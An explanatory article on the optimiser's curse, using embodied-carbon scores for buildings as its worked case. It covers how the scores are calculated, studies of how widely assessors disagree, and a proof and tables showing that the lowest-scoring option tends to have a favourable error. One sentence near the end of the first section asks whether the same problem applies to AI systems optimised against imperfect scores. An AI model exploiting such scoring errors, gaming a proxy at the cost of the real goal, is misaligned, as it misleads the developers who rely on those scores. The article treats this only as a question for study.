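# How optimisation exploits errors in the data it is scored on, with embodied carbon as the case

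## What is an embodied-carbon score?

Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in making, transporting, installing, maintaining and disposing of a building's materials. Assessors measure it in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (kg CO2e), which counts methane, nitrous oxide and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years. Emissions from heating, lighting and running the finished building are called operational carbon. *Whole life carbon assessment for the built environment* (Sturgis, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), the professional standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, cites a United Nations estimate that embodied carbon made up about 12% of global CO2 emissions in 2021 and operational carbon about 28%.

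Nobody can measure these emissions from a finished building, so architects and engineers calculate them. They use the result as a score to choose between suppliers, structural frames, and sometimes thousands of computer-generated designs. Like any estimate, the score contains errors, and someone who picks the design with the lowest score may be picking it partly because of those errors. How serious that is depends on what goes into the score.

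### Counting emissions over a building's life

Assessors calculate embodied carbon using life-cycle assessment (LCA). They add up a product's emissions at each step from the extraction of its raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. For whole buildings in Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 15978:2026* (2026) sets the rules for this calculation, including its boundaries, so that two assessors of the same building should count the same things.

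The method splits a building's life into lettered modules. Modules A1 to A3 cover getting the raw materials, hauling them to the factory and making the product. A4 is the journey from factory to site, and A5 is the construction work, including the material that builders waste. Engineers call the emissions from A1 to A5 upfront carbon. Modules B1 to B5 cover the materials during use, mainly their maintenance, repair and replacement, and C1 to C4 cover demolition, waste treatment and disposal. Embodied carbon is the sum of the emissions from all these modules. It excludes the energy and water that occupants use, which fall under B6 and B7. Assessors report any benefit from later reuse or recycling separately, as module D.

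Production (stages A1 to A3) is usually the largest part of the score. In one model of very low-energy housing, it accounts for about half of all emissions over the building's life, including those from operational energy, according to *A brief guide to calculating embodied carbon* from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers. Many comparisons of materials therefore count only emissions up to the factory gate.

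### Where the carbon factors come from

A carbon factor is the emissions per unit of a material, such as kg CO2e per kg of steel. The best-documented factors come from environmental product declarations (EPDs). A manufacturer commissions a life-cycle assessment (LCA) of its product, an independent verifier checks it, and an organisation called a programme operator publishes a summary of the results as an EPD. Product category rules set how to do the LCA for each type of product, so that two carpet makers, for example, count the same processes and report results per the same unit.

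A fair comparison needs more than shared rules. Simonen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Carbon in the EC3 Tool*, add that the two EPDs should use matching background data for things like electricity, and that the products should do the same job and have similar life cycles after they leave the factory. It makes little sense, for example, to compare the EPDs of a weak concrete for foundations and a strong concrete for a high-rise floor.

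EPDs also vary in how narrowly they apply. Some describe one product from one factory. Others average over all of a manufacturer's plants or over a whole industry, and an industry average can hide large differences between producers.

The alternative to an EPD is a generic database value, a typical figure for a type of material that is usually not based on data directly from manufacturers. The Inventory of Carbon and Energy (ICE) is a well-known British database of this kind. Its publisher has ended free access outside education, so users of *How to calculate embodied carbon*, the Institution's full guide by Gibbons, Orr and Arnold (2025), now have to reconsider where they get their carbon factors.

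Official guidance recommends using a product-specific figure where one exists. In Australia, the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' *Guidance Note* (2026) ranks product-specific factors first, then industry averages, generic databases and values from the wider literature. Sturgis and colleagues express a similar preference by scoring how well a dataset matches the product that the builders use. A recent EPD for that exact product and factory gets 40 points out of 40, while an old ICE value for the same product gets 13.

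Early in a project, though, the designer has not chosen a supplier and often has not settled on a material, so the assessment has to use generic factors. It can use EPDs once the team specifies and buys products. Sturgis and colleagues point out that a team can cut the most carbon at the start of a project, when the assessment is least accurate.

The choice of data source can change which option looks best. *Comparison of embodied greenhouse gas emissions data from environmental product declarations* (Crawford and Stephan, 2022) compares EPDs for Australian ready-mixed concrete with values from a generic database. In the database, emissions rose steadily with strength. The EPDs for similar concretes varied so much that a stronger grade could appear to be the lower-carbon choice, depending on which EPDs a designer compared. Tozan (2022) replaced generic data with EPDs for three exterior walls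 that insulate equally well, and also found that the results depended heavily on the EPDs.

### The score is a sum

For most of a building, the calculation is multiplication and addition. If a design uses quantities q₁, q₂, … of its materials, and their carbon factors are c₁, c₂, …, then the score is

S = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

Take one square metre of a concrete ground-floor slab 120 mm thick, with the quantities and factors from the IStructE article's worked example. The concrete has a volume of 0.12 m³ and, at 2,400 kg per m³, a mass of 288 kg. The steel reinforcing bar, at 90 kg per m³ of concrete, comes to 10.8 kg. With production-stage factors of 0.12 for the concrete and 0.684 for British-made bar:

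- concrete: 288 × 0.12 = 34.6 kg CO2e
- steel bar: 10.8 × 0.684 = 7.4 kg CO2e
- total for A1 to A3: 41.9 kg CO2e per square metre

Transport to site and wasted material raise the total to about 46.5. The article's factors date from 2020 and some will have changed since, but the calculation is the same with newer ones.

Now let the designer choose. The concrete in this example already replaces a quarter of its cement, the ingredient responsible for most of concrete's emissions, with slag from blast furnaces. Mixes of the same strength class with half or three-quarters slag have lower factors. The bar could also come from elsewhere: IStructE puts bar from the United Arab Emirates with no recycled content at about 2.1, three times the British figure. Production-stage scores for the six combinations, in kg CO2e per square metre, are:

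| Cement replaced by slag | Concrete factor | With British bar | With UAE bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.120 | 41.9 | 57.2 |
| 50% | 0.089 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| 75% | 0.063 | 25.5 | 40.8 |

The lowest score is less than half the highest, for a slab with the same dimensions and the same mass of steel.

### What an optimiser does with the sum

An optimiser is any procedure, however simple, that ranks options by S and keeps the lowest. People follow such a procedure when they look for low-carbon products in the Embodied Carbon in Construction Calculator (EC3), a free online database of EPDs. Building Transparency's *EC3 Tool Key Features* (2024) describes users picking a category such as concrete or insulation, filtering by performance and location, sorting by kg CO2e, and looking up which manufacturers have the lowest figures.

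Choosing the product with the lowest declared carbon in each category is a more powerful form of optimisation than it looks. Suppose a building needs ten kinds of product and the database holds twenty interchangeable EPDs for each. That gives 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible buildings. Because S is a sum, and switching suppliers doesn't change the quantities, the building with the lowest score uses the lowest product in every category. A designer can therefore find it by sorting ten lists.

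Comparing structural schemes is harder because the quantities change as well as the factors. A heavier frame may need larger foundations. Simonen and colleagues warn against choosing between materials such as steel and wood from factory-gate EPDs alone, because the materials also differ in how builders install them, how they behave in use and what happens to them afterwards. A team has to assess each scheme as a whole, which it typically does at the concept stage for a handful of candidates.

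Computers can make the same comparison across many more candidates. *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization* (2024) includes a search for the lowest-carbon version of a truss bridge with a main span of 56.5 m. The bridge's members fall into six groups, each made of one of two materials, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The worst combination had almost twice the embodied carbon of the best. The best used each material for three groups, so a designer who chose a single material for the whole bridge would have missed it.

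In *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder*, Røstum, Morlier and colleagues (2025) varied fifteen features of a concrete girder at once, subject to nine constraints. Each design needed a slow structural simulation, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs simulated so far and uses it to choose the next one. Their girder's environmental cost was about 20% lower than conventional design methods would give. A far larger search, for an office building in *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach* (2025), covered up to 4,147,200 options, though it aimed to minimise energy demand, not embodied carbon.

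### Score, true value and error

Write T for the true value, the embodied carbon that a building really causes, and e for the error in its score. Then

S = T + e

Lower scores are better, so a favourable error is negative, meaning that the score understates the building's emissions. Suppose the builders pour the slab 5 mm too thick, so that each square metre takes 300 kg of concrete instead of 288 kg, and the concrete's true factor is 0.13 instead of 0.12. The concrete then causes 39.0 kg of emissions against a score of 34.6 kg, so the error e is −4.4 kg. About 3.0 kg of that comes from the wrong factor and most of the rest from the wrong quantity. For a whole building, e is the sum of many such errors, some favourable and some not.

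T has a definite value only under a fixed set of accounting rules. For example, blast-furnace slag is a by-product of ironmaking, and someone has to decide how much of the ironworks' emissions to assign to the slag. Measurement can't determine the right share, and the slab with 75% slag scores low partly because of the rule chosen. Foster and Anderson, in *Environmental Product Declarations (EPD)*, a briefing for the British construction products industry, list this decision among the accounting choices on which EPDs differ. An EPD that follows different rules from those used to define T therefore contributes an error.

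Even with the rules fixed, almost nobody observes T for a building. Operational energy can be metered, but embodied emissions come from kilns, quarries, ships and power stations in many countries, run by firms that may never learn where their output ended up. Foster and Anderson note that manufacturers often buy through intermediaries or from bulk stockpiles, which can make the supply chain impossible to map. For example, no one can say which oil well supplied the crude for a particular batch of plastic. Manufacturers mostly fill these gaps with generic data. A figure in an EPD is therefore one point from a distribution of possible values, and Foster and Anderson state that the mean and spread of that distribution cannot be obtained in practice.

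An embodied-carbon score is still partly an estimate after the building is finished. Under Sturgis and colleagues' standard, an assessor updates the calculation after completion with the actual quantities, transport and waste, and with EPDs for the products the builders used. This removes errors in the quantities but not those in the EPDs. Replacement and demolition also remain predictions. The assessor has to assume that each worn-out component will be replaced with an identical one, and that the building will be demolished, perhaps 60 years later, using today's methods.

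Even a perfect measurement of a finished building's embodied carbon would not show whether the designer chose the lowest-carbon scheme. A designer who chooses one scheme out of five never builds the other four, so their embodied carbon cannot be measured for comparison.

### Error is not the same as variation

Some differences between carbon figures reflect real differences in emissions. British reinforcing bar and bar from the Emirates have different factors largely because manufacturers make them differently, and a designer who switches to the one with the lower factor cuts real emissions. The purpose of the exercise is to find factories that use cleaner technologies and fuels. If buying one product instead of another would change what reaches the atmosphere, the difference is in T and the designer may legitimately exploit it, but if only the paperwork would change, the difference is in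 e.

The same physical difference can count as part of T or as error, depending on the data. Suppose an engineer scores the slab with the world-average factor for reinforcing bar, 1.99, and the contractor then buys British bar at 0.684. Taking the British figure as correct, the score is too high by 10.8 × (1.99 − 0.684), or about 14 kg per square metre. The variation between steelworks is real, but it becomes error in this slab's score because the factor was not specific to the steel used. For this reason, Building Transparency's *EC3 Uncertainty General Methodology* (2024) treats differences between manufacturers as a source of uncertainty for industry-wide EPDs only. If the engineer used an EPD from the steelworks itself, the difference would be part of T.

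Even specific EPDs can rely on average data. A concrete plant may report its own operations accurately but use an industry-average figure for its cement, which accounts for most of the emissions. Two plants whose cement suppliers have very different emissions can then publish almost the same number, so a designer can't use the scores to choose the lower-carbon concrete.

An optimiser has access only to S, so it cannot distinguish a product made in a clean factory from one whose data understate its emissions. When it picks the building with the lowest score, how much of that building's advantage comes from a lower T, and how much from favourable error? What can anyone do to correct for that error? Do the same analysis and corrections apply to AI systems, which developers also optimise against scores that only approximate what they want?

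## How wrong are the carbon figures?

A building's true embodied carbon is unknown, but researchers can ask several people to score the same building. The true value T is then the same each time, so any difference between two scores comes from their errors:

S₁ − S₂ = (T + e₁) − (T + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

If one consultant estimates an office's embodied carbon at 15,000 tonnes and another estimates it at 22,500, at least one of them is wrong by 3,750 tonnes or more. The comparison can't show which one, and both estimates could be far too low.

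Researchers have made comparisons like this for a window, several offices and housing schemes, a shopping centre and a warehouse. The scores often differ by a factor of two or more. That sounds fatal for anyone trying to pick a low-carbon design, but even a large error leaves a ranking intact if it affects every option equally. So it matters what kind of error it is:

- Random error varies from one figure to the next without a pattern, as when an assessor has to guess which concrete mix a drawing refers to.
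- A consistent offset is an error that one source repeats, as when all the steel factors in a database are 20% too high.
- A gross mistake is a blunder, such as a slipped digit or a figure per tonne that someone reads as a figure per kilogram.
- A choice within the rules is a decision on which the standards allow more than one answer, such as how many years a window lasts. It produces an error only relative to the particular rules that define T.

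### Three consultants, five projects

The most direct test of everyday practice comes from Pomponi, Moncaster and De Wolf (2018), in *Furthering embodied carbon assessment in practice*. They gave three British consultancy firms the drawings and bills of quantities (itemised lists of materials and amounts) for five projects. Each firm assessed all five in its usual way and handed over its spreadsheets. The production-stage results (A1 to A3), in tonnes of CO2e, were:

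| Project | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London office | 15,061 | 21,429 | 22,529 | 1.5 |
| London housing refurbishment | 110 | 260 | 310 | 2.8 |
| Transport infrastructure | 11,677 | 29,984 | 37,246 | 3.2 |
| Housing development | 17,155 | 34,023 | 45,992 | 2.7 |
| Shopping centre | 8,872 | 9,220 | 12,971 | 1.5 |

Pooled over the five projects, the standard deviation between consultants corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. It would be quite ordinary for one consultant's figure to be above or below the average across consultants by that factor.

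The production stage is supposed to be easier to estimate than the other stages. For the office's construction stage (A5), the three figures were 557, 980 and 11,956 tonnes. Some of the consultants' other entries were zero because they had not estimated those stages.

The consultants mostly used the same sources for their carbon factors, chiefly the Inventory of Carbon and Energy, so the choice of database explains little of this variation. They had to fill gaps in the project information themselves. Some bills of quantities listed "reinforced concrete" without a mix. Others did not specify how much of the steel was recycled, which matters because Pomponi and colleagues put the average factor at 2.113 for virgin steel and 0.462 for recycled steel. The consultants also did not all count the same parts of each building. Some left out items such as fittings, and in one assessment of the office,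 building services alone made up 44% of the production-stage figure.

Some comparisons still hold. The highest production-stage figure for the shopping centre (360 kg per square metre of floor) was below the lowest for the office (418 kg), so the shopping centre comes out lower whichever consultant assesses each building. The housing development ranged from 476 to 1,275 kg and the office from 418 to 625 kg, so either could come out lower, depending on which consultant assesses each.

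We can't separate random error from consistent offsets using the published tables. To protect the firms, Pomponi and colleagues shuffled the labels, so "Consultant A" on one project is not "Consultant A" on the next. If the lowest figures usually came from the same firm, a client who used that firm for every option would still get a sensible ranking. The ranking would be much less reliable if the firm with the lowest figure changed at random from project to project.

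### One window, four sets of rules

Carbon figures can disagree because of differences in calculation rules as well as human judgement. *Same product, different score* (Konradsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) calculated the emissions of one imaginary triple-glazed window from a Danish factory under the rules of four EPD programmes: those of Denmark, Norway and Germany, and the Swedish-based EPD International. Each calculation used the same glass, timber, aluminium and factory energy use, and covered the provision of one square metre of window for 25 years.

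The baseline used only the general European standard for construction products and assumed that the window lasts 25 years. The more specific European rules for windows let a manufacturer without its own evidence assume up to 30 years. With that assumption and the accompanying default values, the total was 17% lower than the baseline. The German programme's default is 50 years, and its total was 43% lower.

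If a window lasts 50 years, 25 years of service uses half its life, so only half the emissions from making and disposing of it count. The saving is a little less than 50% because the emissions from washing the window over those 25 years stay the same.

A building assessor can remove most of this difference by taking each window's production-stage figure and applying the same lifetime to all the windows being compared. This works because the emissions from making a window don't depend on the lifetime its EPD assumes. Comparing totals that already include different lifetimes can mislead.

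Other choices are harder to undo because they affect the production-stage figure itself. All four programmes let a manufacturer that buys renewable energy certificates model its electricity as renewable. For a manufacturer without certificates, the Norwegian and German programmes use the national grid mix, while the other two use the "residual" mix, which excludes electricity that other buyers have claimed through certificates. Under the Norwegian rules the production-stage figure was 12% below the baseline, probably for this reason. Maintenance was 83% above the baseline, and the two differences roughly cancelled, so the total alone would suggest that the Norwegian rules made no difference.

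Konradsen and colleagues also cite a study of timber products in which the choice among permitted ways of dividing impacts between co-products changed the results by 2% to 33%, depending on the type of impact. They warn that manufacturers could deliberately publish under whichever rules make their product look best.

Two EPDs may report the same emissions under different modules. In *Methodological Challenges in Aligning EPDs with Whole Life Carbon Limits for Buildings*, Brisson Stapel, Balouktsi and colleagues (2024) looked at how manufacturers report emissions during use. Replacing the glass unit of a window belongs in module B2 (maintenance), but some EPDs put it in B3 (repair) or B4 (replacement). Danish regulations count B4 but not B2. A window whose EPD lists the new glass under B2 would therefore get a lower carbon figure in Denmark than an identical window whose EPD lists it under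 B4.

Precast concrete has a similar problem. It slowly absorbs CO2 from the air, but only about a third of the precast EPDs examined count this absorption. A product whose EPD counts it will show a lower carbon figure than an identical product whose EPD doesn't.

### Offsets between countries and between tools

Annex 72, a research project under the International Energy Agency, ran larger comparisons to see how far national methods agree. In *Comparison of the environmental assessment of an identical office building* (Frischknecht, Birgisdottir and colleagues, 2019), 22 institutions assessed an office in Lustenau, Austria, from the same material quantities, each using its own country's methods and data. Their results for the production stage ranged from 5.7 to 15 kg CO2e per square metre per year. The carbon factors they used varied 2.2-fold for concrete and about sixfold for reinforcing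 steel.

Some of this range is real variation, because reinforcing steel contains more scrap in some countries than in others and cement kilns burn different fuels. Part of it also comes from dividing the emissions by different numbers of years. Most of the methods spread the production emissions over 50 years, but the Danish method used 80, which makes the same emissions look nearly 40% lower. The same paper reports a much wider range, from 10 to 71 kg, for the building's total emissions. That range includes the electricity used in operation and mostly reflects how countries generate power, rather than differences in embodied carbon.

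The project's second comparison is more informative about rankings. In Frischknecht, Ramseier and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the greenhouse gas emissions of a high-rise residential building*, 17 institutions assessed a 12-storey block in Tianjin, China, and broke down the results by building element. For the methods that use a 50-year period, the highest result divided by the lowest was:

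- floors: 2.5
- exterior walls: 2.8
- interior walls: 3.1
- foundations: 3.2
- roofing: 6.1
- windows and doors: 11.8

These ratios are far from equal, so the methods do not differ by a fixed percentage. If they did, changing the method would rescale every design's carbon figure without changing the order of the designs. Some of the gap arises because the methods include different life-cycle stages, but a designer deciding whether to save carbon in the walls or in the windows could still reach different answers under different national methods.

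The choice of software can also shift the figures. For *A Comparative Study of Standardised Inputs and Inconsistent Outputs in LCA Software*, Gong, Vishnupriya and Wilkinson (2025) entered the materials of a small timber-framed warehouse in Auckland into eight tools. The building contains about 13 tonnes of material, most of it concrete. The results ranged from 3,594 to 21,054 kg CO2e, an almost sixfold difference. SimaPro and openLCA, two professional tools that used the same background database, gave 12,163 and 9,424 kg.

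I would be wary of quoting the sixfold range as the error of LCA software.

When the researchers could not find a material in a tool, they substituted the closest match. They also multiplied some results by conversion factors to make the tools' methods comparable, and for some tools they had to assume which method the developer had used. Their breakdown by process is also doubtful, because it attributes 10,324 kg to iron and steel production in openLCA, more than that tool's total for the whole building. The 29% gap between SimaPro and openLCA is better evidence, since both accept detailed material inputs and needed no conversion.

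### Missing materials and slipped digits

The list of quantities that an assessor multiplies by carbon factors is increasingly exported from a digital model of the building. For *The Impact of the Bill of Quantity Export Process from BIM*, Potrc Obrecht, Veselka and colleagues (2025) gave teams in several countries the same model of an Austrian university office. They compared the lists from five teams with a reference list that several experts had checked.

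They found 55 cases of missing materials. Usually a team had listed a composite, such as reinforced concrete, without splitting it into its ingredients. Other materials were missing because the model gave thin layers, such as foils, zero thickness and therefore zero volume. Teams also left out some materials on purpose.

The quantities that did appear were sometimes badly wrong:

- A transposed digit put one value out by a factor of ten.
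- In splitting composites, teams divided where they should have multiplied or applied a factor to the wrong ingredient. One such error made the mineral wool 78% too low.
- A team that used a generic steel content, although the model contained the real one, got a sixteenth of the correct amount of reinforcement.
- The software rounded volumes to two decimal places, which removed 19% of one type of aluminium because it came in many small pieces.

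Some of these errors would not reach the final score. A team that lists "reinforced concrete" as one item may still give it a suitable carbon factor later. But when a material drops out of the calculation, the building nearly always looks better than it is.

*LCA models in building industry practice* (2023) compares nine building assessments by nine practitioners, before and after a review. The review found several errors that significantly changed the material quantities and the carbon results. Notable differences remained after the practitioners corrected these errors, as one would expect if a reviewer can catch gross mistakes but has no grounds for overruling a reasonable assumption.

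The EPDs themselves need checking too. Brisson Stapel, Balouktsi and colleagues (2024), in *Type III Environmental Product Declarations*, examined 12,962 digital EPDs from a shared European portal and asked which of them a building assessor could use. They removed 2,510, or 19%:

| Reason for removal | EPDs |
|---|---|
| Expired | 2,097 |
| No expiry date or no usable unit information | 330 |
| Unit unsuitable for building assessments | 66 |
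| Unclear whether the EPD follows the European standard | 17 |

The audit did not check whether any carbon figure was correct, so it does not show that 19% of EPDs are wrong or that the other 81% are right. An expired EPD may still be accurate. The 66 with unsuitable units are mostly for products such as solar panels, measured per watt of peak output, or lamps, measured per lumen, which is awkward for an assessor who has square metres of panel or a number of lamps.

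It does show how a gross mistake could happen. Most of the EPDs give emissions for one unit of the product, such as 1 kg, but 16% give them for 1,000 units, usually a tonne. The unit and its multiplier are in separate files within each EPD, so a program that misses the multiplier will be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for that 16%. About 5% of the EPDs were labelled with the older version of the European standard although they followed the newer one.

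An earlier audit by Gelowitz and McArthur, summarised by Konradsen and colleagues, covered EPDs for insulation, flooring and cladding. Between 78% and 85% lacked some of the information that the international standard for EPDs requires. Pairs of EPDs that followed different product category rules were not comparable in 73% to 87% of cases, compared with 3% to 12% for pairs that followed the same rules.

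### Which errors can change a ranking

Suppose one engineer scores several designs with the same data. Split the error in each score into a part b that is the same for every design and a part rᵢ that belongs to design i:

Sᵢ = Tᵢ + b + rᵢ

The difference between designs 1 and 2 is then

S₁ − S₂ = (T₁ − T₂) + (r₁ − r₂)

The common part of the error, b, cancels out, so it doesn't change the ranking however large it is. An error that inflates every score by the same percentage also preserves the ranking, but it exaggerates how many kilograms the best design saves.

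Most offsets affect one material and not another, so they can change which design scores better. In the earlier worked example, the concrete slab with 25% slag and British bar scored 41.9 kg per square metre, and the one with 75% slag and bar from the Emirates scored 40.8 kg, so the second looks slightly better. If the database overstates every concrete factor by 20% but its steel factors are correct, the true values are 36.2 kg and 37.8 kg, and the first slab is better. The offset is consistent, but it adds more to the first slab's score because more of that slab's emissions come from concrete.

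If the designer were choosing only between concrete mixes, with the same reinforcing bar in each slab, the same 20% offset would not have changed their ranking. A consistent offset is therefore fairly harmless when the designs being compared are similar, but much less so when the choice is between concrete and timber.

The source of the figures also matters. An engineer who compares five frames with one database and one tool gives them all the same offsets and makes the same choices within the rules each time. A buyer who sorts twenty EPDs from a product database compares figures from up to twenty manufacturers, whose consultants may have used different programmes, background data and assumptions about electricity. The offset then differs from product to product, and it can decide which one comes first.

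Random errors and gross mistakes can change a ranking in either situation. Using the same carbon factor for every design cancels some random error, because a wrong guess about the concrete mix then affects all of them. But a mistyped digit usually affects only one design, and if it lowers that design's carbon figure, it can be enough to rank the design first.

### Errors that every assessor shares

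Comparing assessors reveals only the errors on which they differ. Each assessor's error is u + v, where u is common to all of them and v is the assessor's own. Subtracting one assessor's score from another's cancels u, just as b cancelled above. Averaging the scores of a thousand assessors would remove most of v but leave u unchanged.

There are good reasons to expect a sizeable u. Pomponi and colleagues' three consultants relied heavily on one inventory and started from the same bills of quantities. If the inventory's factor for cement were too low, or a bill omitted some of the steel, all three estimates would have shared the error. The ten versions of Konradsen and colleagues' window used one set of product data, so comparing them doesn't test how accurately real manufacturers report what happens in their factories.

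Close agreement can also be accidental. For the London office over its longer lifespan of 60 years, two of the three consultants' stage figures add up to 37,546 and 36,976 tonnes. These totals are less than 2% apart because large disagreements over individual stages happened to cancel. One consultant put the construction stage at 980 tonnes and the use stage at 18,603, while the other put them at 11,956 and 2,460.

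All assessors can share an error that affects only one of the options. If one manufacturer's EPD understates a product's emissions by 30%, every assessor who uses it will repeat the error for that product alone. They will agree with each other, and they will all rank the product too highly. This is the worst case for an optimiser, and repeating the assessment with the same EPD would not expose it.

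A better experiment would have several assessors each score several competing designs for the same building, and would publish which assessor produced which score. Researchers could then separate each assessor's general tendency to score high or low, which doesn't change how that assessor ranks the designs, from errors specific to one design, which do. Pomponi and colleagues collected fifteen assessments in a similar way, but their five projects were not alternatives to one another, and the assessor labels were shuffled, so the two kinds of error can't be separated.

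For now, the factor of 1.6 between consultants is a rough guide. It probably overstates the error that matters when a single firm ranks several designs, because it includes each consultant's general tendency to estimate high or low, which would cancel in that comparison. But it also leaves out any errors the consultants shared, which makes the figure lower than it would otherwise be.

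## Why does choosing the best score select for error?

Take two concrete slabs that each cause 40 kg CO2e per square metre. Suppose the scoring method is right on average but imprecise, so that each slab scores either 36 or 44 with equal probability. A designer scores both and keeps the lower. Four results are equally likely:

| First slab | Second slab | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 36 |
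| 36 | 44 | 36 |
| 44 | 36 | 36 |
| 44 | 44 | 44 |

The lower of the two scores averages 38, which is 2 kg too low, although each slab's score averages the correct 40. This happens because the designer gets a 36 if either slab scores low, but a 44 only if both score high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The optimiser's curse is the expected gap between the winning option's score and its true value that arises from choosing the option for its score. It can occur even when the scoring method is unbiased, and it applies to any number of options.

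### The proof

Suppose a designer scores n designs and the errors are unbiased, meaning that each design's error would average zero if many assessors independently repeated the whole scoring exercise. E[…] denotes the average over those repeats, so E[Sᵢ] = Tᵢ for every design i.

Let m be the design with the lowest true value, and k the design with the lowest score. The designer chooses k and never learns which design is m. The design m is the same in every repeat, but k can change because it depends on the errors.

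1. The chosen design has the lowest score, so Sₖ ≤ Sₘ. This holds in every repeat, so it also holds on average: E[Sₖ] ≤ E[Sₘ].
2. The errors play no part in determining which design is m, so its error averages zero like any other design's: E[Sₘ] = Tₘ.
3. No design has a lower true value than the best one, so Tₘ ≤ Tₖ in every repeat, and Tₘ ≤ E[Tₖ].

Together these give

E[min S] ≤ min T ≤ E[T of the chosen design]

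So the winning score is on average no higher than the true value of the best design, which is no higher than the true value of the winning design. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average gap between the winning score and the winning design's true value is zero only if the best design is certain to win.

Step 2 does not show that the chosen design's score is right on average, because k depends on the errors. A design is more likely to win when its error is favourable, so the repeats in which it wins are not a fair sample of its errors.

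The losing designs have the opposite bias. In the slab example, the higher of the two scores averages 42, so the errors of winner and loser cancel on average. An auditor who checked every score would find no bias, while one who checked only the designs that got built would conclude that the scoring method gives scores that are too low.

Business researchers knew of the effect before it had this name. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes two earlier accounts. Keith Brown showed in 1974 that a firm that picks a few investment projects from many will tend to earn less than it projected, even if its projections are unbiased over the whole set. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the tendency of outcomes to be worse than the decision maker expected when there is great uncertainty or there are many alternatives.

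### How the gap grows with the number of options

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest numerical example, in which three options have the same true value. The errors in their scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the winner's error is 0.85 standard deviations in its favour. If the errors have a standard deviation of 30 kg, the winning design's score is on average about 25 kg too low.

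With more options, an extreme error becomes more likely. The chance that one design has a favourable error of at least two standard deviations is about 2.3%. The chance that at least one design in ten does is 21%, and for fifty it is 68%. When all the true values are equal, the design with the most favourable error always wins, so the expected gap is just the expected size of that error:

| Number of options | Expected gap, in standard deviations of the error |
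|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The growth is slow because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. The chance of an error beyond x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Among n designs, the most extreme error tends to lie near the point where the expected number of larger errors is about one. Setting n × e^(−x²/2) = 1 gives

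x = √(2 ln n)

For 1,000 options this gives 3.72, somewhat above the exact 3.24, but it describes the growth well. Squaring the number of options multiplies x by only √2, or about 1.4. Small searches are not safe either, because ten options already produce almost half the gap that a thousand do.

The table assumes that every option has its own independent error, but a computer can generate far more designs than there are independent errors. In the earlier example, ten product categories with twenty EPDs each allowed about ten trillion buildings, all drawn from the same 200 EPDs. Suppose the products within each category are truly identical, and each EPD's error contributes a standard deviation of σ to the building's total. The lowest EPD in each category is then 1.87σ too low on average, so the building's total is 18.7σ too low on average. Treating the ten trillion totals as independent would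 give more than 23σ.

An error of 18.7σ is still large. If the designer had picked one product at random from each list, the ten errors would have partly cancelled, and the total would typically have been off by about 3.2σ in either direction. Taking the best-scoring product from each list selects a favourable error each time, so the errors add up.

Errors that the options share reduce the average gap between the winner's score and its true value. If both slabs in the opening example always score low together or high together, the lower score is 36 half the time and 44 half the time, so it averages 40 and the gap disappears. Smith and Winkler use a similar two-option example to show that positive correlation between errors shrinks the gap. Negative correlation enlarges it. If one slab scores 36 whenever the other scores 44, the winner always scores 36 and the gap doubles to 4 kg.

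This is the same cancellation as for the common error b in the previous section. An engineer who ranks designs with one database and one tool should therefore use the spread of the errors specific to each design as σ.

### When the options really differ

The winner's score is most biased when the options are equally good. If one design is much better than the rest, it will usually win whatever the errors are, and a design that always wins has an error that averages zero.

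Smith and Winkler measured this with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, attributing the mistake to an error in their simulation. The gap is larger, and shrinks more slowly, than they first reported. Ben-Haim's notes still have the old figures.

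| Separation between true values | Gap as first published | Corrected gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | none is wrong | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2% | 0.05 |

The last column is how much worse, on average, the chosen option is than the best one. It follows from the same assumptions as the correction, though it isn't part of it.

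The proof also suggests what went wrong in 2006. It splits the curse into the gap between the winning score and the best option's true value, and the gap between the best option's true value and the chosen option's. The old figures match the first gap almost exactly. The original simulation probably compared the winning score with the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's, and so left out the loss from choosing wrongly. At a separation of 1.0, adding the missing 0.32 to the published 0.22 gives the corrected 0.54.

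The table shows that an overstated score, a wrong choice and the loss from that choice are separate harms that don't rise and fall together. The score is most overstated when the options are identical, but then no choice causes a loss. The average loss is greatest at separations of about 0.8 to 1.0, where the options differ enough to matter but not enough for the scores to identify the best one reliably. It is greater at 1.0 than at 0.4, even though the designer chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time at 1.0 and half the time at 0.4.

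Thaler makes a related distinction for auctions between a bidder who loses money by paying more for an oil tract than it is worth and one who is only disappointed, because the tract makes a smaller profit than the firm's experts had estimated.

### How much of the apparent saving is real?

Designers don't usually know how far apart the true values are, but they may be able to say roughly how much designs of a certain kind vary. Suppose the true values vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ and are independent of the true values. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the scores have variance τ² + σ². The share of this that comes from real differences is the reliability ratio:

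ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the scores contain no error, ρ is 1. If the designs are truly identical, as in the slab example, ρ is 0.

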